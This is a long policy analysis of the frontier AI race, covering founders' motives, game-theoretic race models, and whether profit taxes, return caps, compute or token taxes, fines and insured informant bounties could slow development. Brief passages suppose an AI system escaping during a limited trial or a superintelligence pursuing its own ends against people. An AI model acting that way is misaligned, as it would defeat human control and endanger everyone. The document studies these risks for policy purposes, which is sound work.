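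### Motives other than money

Profit explains the investors' behavior better than the founders'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives two other motives in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that holding back could leave AI to authoritarian powers.

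Chief executives have reason to make their motives sound good, but Anthropic's legal structure is some evidence that profit isn't the company's only motive. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Outside shareholders get little control, but they wouldn't buy the shares unless they expected a return.

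National security and scientific prestige can also motivate AI projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The survey predates ChatGPT by two years, so the current investment boom can't have started those programmes. But most of them could never afford a frontier training run. Prestige and conviction attract talented people, often at lower pay, while data centres require money from investors or a state. If the expected profits vanished, many founders would still want to build superintelligence, but they would need other funding.

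### Why someone who knows the danger may go ahead

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" (quoted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company went ahead with the listing and raised more than $100 billion. Two ordinary features of the situation can explain this decision, which looks bizarre if we assume that nobody would knowingly help to cause extinction.

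One reason people might build AI that they know could cause extinction is that most of the harm would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far. They think there is a 1% chance that it threatens humanity, and calling off the project would badly damage their career. Stopping is worth it to them only if they value the future of humanity more than a hundred times as much as their career. Many people care a great deal about humanity but not that much, especially if the catastrophe might be decades away.

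Customers face the same choice on a smaller scale. In another example, an AI lawyer costs $100 and a human lawyer costs $10,000. The client thinks using AI lawyers gradually takes power away from people, but one case makes almost no difference, and choosing the AI saves $9,900.

The other feature is that rivals may impose the risk even if one company stops. Suppose three companies each add an independent 10% chance of extinction. The total risk is 27%. If one company stops, it gives up all its expected profit, and the total falls only to 19%. If its engineers and chips go to the other two, the total may hardly fall at all. An individual engineer's resignation makes even less difference, because it matters only to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. Each company could therefore have good reason to continue even if all three would prefer that everyone stop.

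This reasoning is weaker for the head of a leading company, who directs billions of dollars and can influence rivals and governments. Amodei now says the industry must slow how fast it improves AI. But the only step he commits Anthropic to taking alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the rate of progress would come through coordination with others. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

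### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

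A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Against this, its AI becomes more dangerous by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

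*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with *s* limited to a maximum of 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more to the outcome and cutting corners gains less.

The formulas for the three cases in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
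|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how they compare with their rivals, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In Polborn's model, by contrast, extra competitors make the race less reckless, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a deterrent should aim for fewer companies.

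The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes that every team takes part, so it can't show whether profit draws them into the race. But the prize need not be money. Two governments that dread each other's victory have high enmity even with no hope of profit. Sharing the winner's gains should make the race safer if the enmity comes from profit, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies. Sharing profits would help much less if the enmity comes from fear of the other side.

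Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game is very different from a company with a board and regulators, but the result suggests that measures that hurt some companies more than others could be dangerous, because companies that fall behind may take more risks to catch up.

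### Would lower profits reduce investment?

OpenAI's difficulties suggest that investors respond to doubts about profit, but slowly. In October 2026, technology shares sold off globally as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI scaled back its funding round and gave investors more time to commit. Yet its spending sped up in the second half of the year, because it could draw on money it had raised when investors were keener. Anthropic still raised more than $100 billion in November.

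Long contracts add to the delay. A company that has agreed to rent chips until 2029 saves little by leaving them idle, even if it no longer expects much profit from them. If a developer goes bankrupt, another can rent its chips, probably at a lower price. A fall in expected profit should therefore reduce orders for new data centres much more than the use of those already running.

It also matters which profits fall. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing, they take 18 months. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For the industry as a whole, a cut of 0.25% in the cumulative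 hazard is enough. A racing company demands 8.3%:

- 0.25% because it would rather have its payoff sooner
- 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 7.5% because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial prize

These numbers come from a scenario, not from observing companies. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the fast race he had assumed, so the contest's large role is partly built in. In the model, the effect of reducing profits depends on which profits are reduced. Every company receives some value if the world survives, and the winner gets an extra prize. Taking the same fraction of both leaves each company's best choice unchanged. Halving only the winner's prize would slow the companies down and reduce the 8.3% to about 5.8%.

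However, the model assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the companies earn, which leaves out the role of investors. In practice, an even cut in everyone's profits could slow the race by making it harder to raise money. The case for reducing profit in general therefore depends on the supply of capital, unlike the case for reducing the advantage of finishing first.

### Would less investment slow progress?

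Investment pays directly for compute, but it affects algorithms less directly, through salaries and experiments.

Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, or twice a year. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which is equivalent to another one and a half doublings a year. Together they make three and a half doublings a year. On this rough calculation, if investment fell so far that nobody added any chips, but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 43% of its former pace. That large a slowdown would take a collapse in investment, and a modest fall would have much less effect.

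With fewer chips, researchers would also run fewer experiments, and progress would fall below 43%. But a company can protect its research by taking chips away from customers, because the same kinds of chips can be used to answer customers' questions or train the next model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, over half its operating costs. A company that lost its customers might even have more chips for research until its money ran out.

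Cutting compute also slows research less than proportionally if Gan is right that research has diminishing returns. In his model, a company has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. If it cuts the share of compute it gives to research from 50% to 25%, the journey takes 22 months instead of 18. Gan assumes these returns rather than measuring them, so the exact delay means little. If real returns are closer to proportional, losing investment would slow research more.

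Automated research makes the distinction between compute and algorithms less clear, because compute can do some of the work of human researchers. Amodei says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. Automation gives money more influence over algorithms, which strengthens the case for cutting investment early. But a company with enough chips could keep speeding up after new investment had stopped.

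### Would governments replace the private money?

OpenAI forecasts spending about $171 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A government could afford that, since the United States spends several times as much on its military. Governments also built nuclear arsenals without expecting to profit from them. Weak commercial prospects wouldn't deter a state that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power, and falling private demand would make the chips cheaper.

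A government that reduced profits because it feared extinction could pay for the same work itself, but it would be unlikely to do so openly. Its military might still fund a smaller programme, and a rival government might see a chance to get ahead. Neither would have to replace all the private money to matter, because the aim would be a strategic advantage rather than a product for hundreds of millions of customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A smaller state programme could therefore advance more slowly than today's companies but with more danger at each step.

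The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason to doubt that anyone will cut off funding. After a conference where many participants feared that superintelligence would kill everyone, he wrote: "We are not slowing down AI development because its economic value is too high." He finds this reassuring. In the argument he is answering, superintelligence would kill us because it saw us as a threat to its existence, but Gans thinks people wouldn't threaten something so valuable to them.

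That reassurance doesn't cover the kind of system Nielsen describes, which uses the Earth for its own ends whether or not it feels threatened. It would also matter whether the system still needed people, not just whether they valued it.

Gans's explanation for the lack of a slowdown is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that society has weighed the risk and accepted it, because companies in a race can keep going even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down. His point also concerns economic value, which is broader than profit. If a drug company uses AI to develop a treatment, much of the benefit goes to patients and some to the drug company, while the AI developer gets only its fee. Even if a government removed most of the developer's profit, patients, businesses and voters could still want the next model.

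## Could taxes or profit caps slow the frontier?

A government could make frontier AI less lucrative by taxing developers' profits, capping investors' returns, taxing the compute used to build models, or taxing customers' use of them, and each measure would affect a different decision.

| Measure | What it falls on | Who pays | Decision it changes | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Revenue minus costs | Developer, and so its shareholders | Whether to invest, mostly where losses bring no relief | Book the profit in a low-tax country |
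| Cap on returns | Payouts above a multiple of the stake | Investors in the winning company | Whether to back a long shot | Take the money through supply contracts |
| Compute tax | Calculations used for training or research | Developer | How large a model to train and how many experiments to run | Relabel the work, or do it abroad |
| Token tax | The text a model processes for customers | Customers, if developers raise prices | How much AI to buy | Run an open model on private machines |

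In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Mellon researchers Faivre and Cen (2026) offer a rule for choosing among such taxes. The case for a tax as a deterrent is stronger the closer it is to the harmful activity, while a tax closer to profits is better justified as a way to share the gains or pay for oversight. By that rule, a profit tax is a poor deterrent. But investors fund frontier development because they expect large profits, so a profit tax might still slow it by discouraging investment.

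### What a profit tax does to an investor

Suppose an investor can put 100 into a project that has a 10% chance of paying 3,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The investor is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. The average payout is 300, so the expected gain is 200.

A 50% tax takes 1,450 of the 2,900 profit if the project succeeds. If it fails and the tax has full loss relief, the government refunds half of the lost stake.

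| Policy | Gain if the project succeeds | Loss if it fails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 2,900 | 100 | 200 |
| 50% tax with full loss relief | 1,450 | 50 | 100 |
| 50% tax without loss relief | 1,450 | 100 | 55 |
| Payout capped at ten times the stake | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The project goes ahead under both versions of the tax. With full relief, no rate below 100% would stop it, because the government takes the same share of gains and losses. The investor has 50 at risk and expects to gain 100, the same ratio as before. Without relief, the rate would have to exceed 69% to stop the project.

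Most investors' dislike of risk doesn't make the tax an effective deterrent, because full relief for losses also halves the gap between the best and worst results. A tax on AI alone would deter more AI investment than a general one, because investors could put their money elsewhere. An investor who could expect a gain of 120 from an untaxed drug company would leave AI under either version of the tax.

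Real tax systems usually fall between the two versions. A company can typically deduct its losses from profits in later years, but this doesn't help if it goes bankrupt first. Google can deduct AI losses from its advertising profits, while OpenAI has no other business to absorb them. A profit tax would therefore tend to hit specialized developers harder than the technology giants. It would also collect almost nothing from a loss-making developer today, so it could deter investment only if investors expected the tax to last until the developer made a profit.

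AI profit is also hard to define. Faivre and Cen suggest making diversified companies report their AI profits separately or move their AI work into a dedicated subsidiary. Either rule would give accountants a reason to assign costs to AI and revenue to the rest of the business.

### Limiting the largest payoffs

A cap at ten times the stake removes the whole expected gain in the example, although it still lets a successful investor make a profit of 900%. Its effect depends on the odds and size of the payoff. The cap wouldn't affect an investor who stakes 100 for a 50% chance of receiving 400. An investor who stakes 100 for a 1% chance of receiving 30,000 has the same expected gain as in the example, but the cap turns it into an expected loss of 90.

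Limiting the largest payoffs therefore deters more than an ordinary tax does, at least for bets that depend on a small chance of an enormous win. Building superintelligence looks like that kind of bet. Likewise, in Gan's model of the race, cutting the winner's prize slowed the companies more than cutting every reward equally did.

A windfall clause is a milder version, in which a company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That threshold would now be over $1 trillion a year, which is more than the total revenue OpenAI has forecast for the five years to 2030. Such a promise would deter hardly anyone, but its main purpose is to share the gains.

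A windfall tax is compulsory and could start at much lower profits. Faivre and Cen think it may suit the risks of very large models, because it falls on the companies that earn most from them. But the tax doesn't put a price on any particular harm, as they concede, so a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one with the same profit.

OpenAI has tried a voluntary cap. In 2019 it was a non-profit that needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

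The original cap was too loose to deter much. It wouldn't have reduced the payout of 3,000 in the example, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars under the capped structure. A cap set at a fixed multiple also becomes looser as the company's valuation rises. For someone buying shares at OpenAI's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a hundredfold return would require the company to be worth $125 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

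Even so, the structure became an obstacle when OpenAI needed much larger sums. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap, and the non-profit has a stake of about 26%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the old structure had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors.

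A voluntary cap is weak for that reason. The company has to raise money from the people whose returns it limits, while its rivals offer unlimited returns. A law that covered every developer in a country would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. OpenAI's experience is therefore evidence against relying on promises, but much weaker evidence about a compulsory cap.

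Even a compulsory cap on investors' returns wouldn't necessarily limit the developer. Under OpenAI's old structure, returns above the cap would have gone to a non-profit that could have spent them on more AI. Investors that are also suppliers could respond to a cap by asking for higher prices. Amazon, for instance, owns shares in Anthropic and sells it compute.

### Putting a price on extinction

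In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct an activity that harms other people. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to that harm. If a factory's smoke does 30 dollars of damage for each tonne of steel, a tax of 30 dollars a tonne makes the owner produce only steel worth more than the cost of making it plus the damage.

Nobody knows how large a tax on extinction risk should be, because well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Suppose we value a life at $10 million and count only the eight billion people now alive. The tax on a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then be $80 billion, about half of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute and infrastructure in an average year. At one in a thousand, it would be $80 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

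A government can tax ordinary pollution, watch what happens and adjust the rate. If it sets the tax on developing superintelligence too low, humanity may go extinct before the government can raise it. Setting the tax too high does real harm by delaying the benefits, but the government can correct that later. This asymmetry favors starting with a high tax, or limiting development directly instead of guessing the right rate.

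*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarizes a more general version of that argument by the economist Martin Weitzman. A limit on quantity works better than a tax when companies' marginal costs are fairly flat, because a small mistake in the tax then causes a large mistake in how much they produce.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that a tax can fail because the developer and the regulator disagree about how much damage a model will do. Suppose the regulator expects 100 units of damage and the developer expects 10. If the tax equals whatever damage occurs, the developer expects to pay only 10 and releases the model too readily. The regulator could correct for this by multiplying the rate by ten, but it can't see what the developer believes. Staged approval works better in their model. The regulator either allows release or requires a trial with a limited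 group of users, then uses the trial results to decide whether to permit a wider launch. This is sensible for fraud or disinformation, which a small trial can reveal, but it offers less protection against a system that could escape during the trial.

### A tax that changes as evidence arrives

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but if a disaster comes, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

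In their example, there is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for more caution because a more capable technology also does more damage.

Left alone, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of that damage. In this example, the tax that corrects the problem, as a share of a sector's output, is

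*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (*δ* − *γ*) / (*ρ* − *g*)

Here *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The yearly damage is *δ* times output, and the company bears a share *γ* of that damage. Dividing by the discount rate *ρ* minus the growth rate *g* adds up the damage over all future years.

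If a disaster in a sector would do damage worth four times output and the company would bear half of it, the tax is 71% of output when *μ* = 0.2, *λ* = 0.05, *η* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.026. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8% and the tax to 30%. But if *g* is 0.038, the initial tax is 500% of output. A difference of 1.2 percentage points in forecast growth makes a heavy tax prohibitive, so even a regulator with the right model could easily get the rate wrong.

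Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that taxes tailored to each sector can produce the ideal pace of adoption, but a single rate generally can't, because it doesn't change the order in which sectors adopt. For instance, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so it would adopt early when it ought to wait. They show that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen is better than no regulation, and that combining such a ban with a uniform tax is better than either alone.

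The model supports gradual adoption and a mix of taxes and prohibitions, but it describes the use of a finished technology. A developer could lose control of a superintelligence before any other company had adopted it. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, some early adoption becomes more valuable.

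### Taxing use

Brian Slesinsky suggested a small tax on every call to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running in loops without supervision. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Mowshowitz objected that this would tax fairly safe everyday use but not training. It could even favor more dangerous models. With a tax of $1 a call, using a small model that needs ten calls for a task would incur $10 in tax, while using a large model that needs one call would incur $1.

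A token tax avoids that problem by charging for the amount of text. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers already bill many customers by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, proposes a percentage surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, the country where the customer lives would collect ten cents on each dollar of tokens, so countries without AI companies of their own would also benefit.

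Irwin and colleagues propose a tax to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over paid work. They designed it to avoid discouraging investment. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else, and only to developers with revenue above a threshold. These features make sense for raising revenue, but they also mean the tax would do little to slow the frontier. Any slowdown would come indirectly, as lower sales left developers with less to spend on research.

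Collecting the tax would be harder than the existing bills suggest. A developer could report too few tokens, or a business could run an open model on its own machines and report nothing. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the token counts from outside. If that failed, the tax would be an average charge for that type of model, and inspecting the model's internal workings would be the last resort. They acknowledge that the first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now only the intrusive inspections would work.

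### Taxing or capping compute

Unlike a token tax, a compute tax can cover training. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer halves the calculations needed for an answer, the compute tax on that answer also halves, even though the answer still replaces the same amount of human work. A token tax would stay the same. Efficiency gains also make a compute tax less effective at slowing the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the tax on reaching that capability falls by about 65% in a year unless the government raises the rate.

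Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training runs that rises faster than the compute they use. If the tax grew with the square of the compute, a developer would owe 100 for one run of ten units, but only 10 in total for ten runs of one unit each. A developer who split up the work to save tax would end up with smaller models, which is the result he wants. He also considers taxing the chips themselves, which would give the government a record of who owns them.

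Final training runs, however, may use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, cites that figure, which comes from an estimate for one company in one year. Much of the rest goes on experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a tax on large runs barely touches them. felipecalerof would therefore restrict the total compute each company can use for research in a year:

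- a hard cap that no company may exceed
- a tax that rises steeply as a company approaches the cap
- a separate limit on any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous model

A company could earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the risk of moving faster. That would give it a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

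Unlike the token tax, this proposal aims directly at slowing development, although felipecalerof isn't sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable. It combines a cap with a tax because they suit different harms. A cap makes sense if crossing some level of capability could suddenly cause a catastrophe. A tax suits harms that grow more smoothly, and it lets the most valuable research continue. But as AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more tax, so the tax alone would slow them less and less.

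Developers could evade the rules by describing research as customer service or by splitting into several companies, each with its own cap. An inspector could estimate research compute by subtracting what customers use from the total, but a dishonest company could falsify that figure too. The limit on single training runs helps because a huge run is harder to disguise. felipecalerof also concedes that caps on individual companies would bind only the leaders and let others catch up.

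Any tax on compute also gives companies a reason to move their compute abroad. Mowshowitz doubts that China would accept a prohibitive tax if it refused every other way of slowing down, and he expects tax havens to sell untaxed AI. He still thinks training runs are much easier to find and tax than everyday use. When a powerful model is in use, officials can at least ask whether its developer paid the tax.

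### What governments want the money for

Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while many other AI laws would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

Most of the American proposals they list would raise or share money. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which would raise the cost of both training and using models but wouldn't single out frontier models.

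A tax designed to raise revenue can work against one designed to slow AI. A deterrent tax succeeds by shrinking the taxed activity, which also shrinks the revenue. If a public fund owns shares in AI companies, or a token tax pays for pensions, slowing the frontier costs the government money. Earmarking the revenue for regulators wouldn't remove the conflict, because their budget would then depend on the industry they regulate.

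The economist Kaushik Basu wants a tax for a different reason. He fears that a few owners of powerful AI could become stronger than most governments. In a 2026 column for Mint, he proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. The tax would reduce what founders keep after they win, but it wouldn't make a training run more expensive, so it would be a slow and indirect deterrent. Basu also describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leaves every company worse off. That favors a compulsory tax over voluntary caps like OpenAI's. He argues that the United States should seek a global agreement with China, but that failing to get one wouldn't justify developing AI at full speed.

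## Could fines, bounties and liability deter developers?

A fine deters someone who cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from the offence. The economist Gary Becker set out this condition in 1968. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 million from a forbidden training run and has a 5% chance of being caught. The fine must then exceed $200 million. If the chance rises to 50%, a fine over $20 million is enough.

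A government can save money on enforcement by setting very high fines, but only up to a point, because nobody can pay more than they own. For an engineer with $1 million in savings, a fine of $200 million is no worse than a fine of $1 million. At a 5% chance of detection, neither would outweigh a gain of more than $50,000.

The fines that lawmakers discuss are too small to deter the largest developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day.

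### How a fine-insured bounty would work

A fine-insured bounty is meant to help meet both parts of Becker's condition. Paying informants raises the chance of detection, and insurance lets the state collect fines that offenders couldn't pay themselves. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the system for nearly all crime. Everyone would have to carry insurance against at least a few million dollars of legal penalties. Private bounty hunters would gather evidence and prosecute, and would earn money only if they won a conviction.

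Extinction Bounties, the site that promotes Andrew Quinn's version, applies the system to AI:

1. A legislature defines an offence, such as training a model more powerful than those that already exist.
2. It sets a fine to match the harm the offence might do.
3. An informant proves the offence and receives a bounty out of the fine.
4. The offender's insurer pays the fine.
5. Insurers, knowing they may have to pay, charge risky clients higher premiums and watch them closely.

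The premium matters because developers pay it whether or not anybody catches them. If the fine is $50 million and an insurer sees a 10% chance of a conviction this year, it will charge at least $5 million. An insurer can also act on evidence that would not persuade a court. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* illustrates this with a story about an engineer who needs insurance for a new job. The underwriter has seen photographs of her future employer's careless building work and asks for a quarter of her salary. Other recruits face similar terms, so nobody will work there, and the company goes bankrupt without a trial.

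Letting insurers close a company on suspicion alone would give them a lot of power. Competition would help if the suspicion were wrong, since a rival insurer could profit by offering a lower premium. But clients with something to hide would refuse to share their records, so an honest company that refused in order to protect its research might have to pay the same premium as a guilty one.

Hanson would make insurance compulsory and reserve other official punishments for people who don't have it. Extinction Bounties does not settle whether every software engineer should have to buy a policy. In *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, it proposes jail for offenders who run out of money. Voluntary insurance would weaken the scheme where it matters most, because someone determined to build a forbidden system could skip the policy and hope not to be caught.

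### How likely is somebody to report?

A frontier project needs many people, and any of them might inform on it. If *n* people know about an offence and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 100 people, this gives 63% if *p* is 1% and 95% if *p* is 3%. Quinn's 2025 report on the proposal misprints the formula, and he discloses that he drafted the text with an AI tool, but the reasoning behind the formula is standard probability.

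The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that employees act independently. Colleagues talk to each other, hold shares in the same company and often took the job because they share its aims. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten nobody would ever inform, and that in the tenth each employee has a 30% chance of doing so. The average is still 3%, but the chance that someone informs on a company of 100 people falls from 95% to 10%. A company could also tell fewer people. If ten know the whole plan and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 26%.

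There is some reason to doubt that AI employees decide independently whether to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter together in June 2024, asking for the right to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. A bounty would have to compete with sums of that size. But it could also make people report sooner, because only the first informant gets paid.

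If the chance of a report is 63% and half of all reports lead to a conviction, the fine needed to deter a $10 million gain falls from $200 million to about $32 million. At the same odds, a personal fine of a little over $3 million would deter an engineer who stood to earn an extra $1 million.

Deterring a whole company is much harder. If continuing to develop AI were worth $125 billion to OpenAI, a tenth of its recent valuation, the fine would have to be nearly $400 billion. No insurer sells cover on that scale. Bounties therefore look more likely to deter employees than to make the business unprofitable, though a company that can't hire engineers won't make much progress.

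### Bribes, false tips and vague offences

An informant may prefer a bribe to a bounty. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a lab faces a $50 million fine, of which the informant would receive $10 million. If the lab pays the informant $15 million to keep quiet, both are better off. The story in *The Forward* similarly ends with rumours that the insurer secretly sold its evidence back to the failed company's founder.

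Such deals are risky for the person paying. Hanson notes in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that the informant may be bluffing, come back for more money, or not be the only one with the evidence. If a lab pays each informant $15 million, it can silence three people, but bribing a fourth would bring the total cost above the fine. Bribery is therefore a bigger threat when only a few people know about the offence.

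Hanson suggests in *Expand Bounty Hunting* that keeping the bounty close to the fine avoids many of these problems, although a high fine with a low bounty deters crime more cheaply. If the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban private deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. Under that ban, a hunter who learns that somebody is about to commit an offence can't sell the insurer a warning, and may wait for the offence to collect the bounty. This seems especially serious for AI, where the purpose is to prevent a dangerous training run from happening at all.

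False reports are easier to discourage, since an informant earns nothing without a conviction and Hanson would make hunters pay for any harm they cause. But someone still has to read the tips, and American whistleblower lawyers say AI is already causing a surge in tips to financial regulators, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026). The lawyers, who earn their living from such cases, expect some of these tips to become good cases.

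The vagueness of the offence is a worse problem. Extinction Bounties says the definition should probably stay "a little fuzzy". Existing models would be allowed, while training a more powerful one would "probably" deserve a fine. Insurers can't confidently price the risk of being fined under such a rule, and people can't be sure they are obeying it. Suppose the fine is $50 million and a safety researcher who has done nothing wrong faces a 2% risk of conviction. The expected fine is $1 million, so an insurer would have to charge at least that much. Most researchers in that position would change fields. Raising the fine to deter the guilty also raises the expected cost to the innocent, and only a clear definition or reliable courts can distinguish between them.

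### Do paid informants work elsewhere?

*Extinction Bounties* cites two American programmes that already pay people for evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

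| Fiscal year | Tips received | Paid to informants | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

Money clearly attracts informants. But between 2023 and 2026, tips rose by 44% while enforcement actions fell by 56%. The commission in charge says it prefers fewer and better cases. Tips are of little use if the regulator doesn't pursue them. Hanson's bounty hunters wouldn't have to rely on the regulator, because they would prosecute cases themselves.

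Few informants receive anything. The SEC paid 65 people in 2026. In 2025 it paid 48 and turned down 275 applicants, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). Cases take years, so dividing one year's awards by its tips doesn't give a success rate, but someone deciding whether to risk a career would notice how few people are paid. Awards also vary widely in size, and one in April 2026 was worth more than $50 million.

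The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government, is closer to what Hanson has in mind. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, even if the Justice Department declines to join the case. In fiscal year 2024 the department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act, over $2.4 billion of it from cases that private people started.

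These results are good evidence that rewards uncover offences that organizations want to hide, but weaker evidence that rewards deter them, because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to commit. Fraud is also easier to punish than dangerous research because it is already illegal, it leaves financial records, and the offender has usually gained money that a court can take back.

### Damages for near misses

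Fines punish an act, such as a training run, whether or not it hurts anyone. Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, so it can't apply after an extinction. No company could pay the damages either. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $800 trillion, more than six years of world output.

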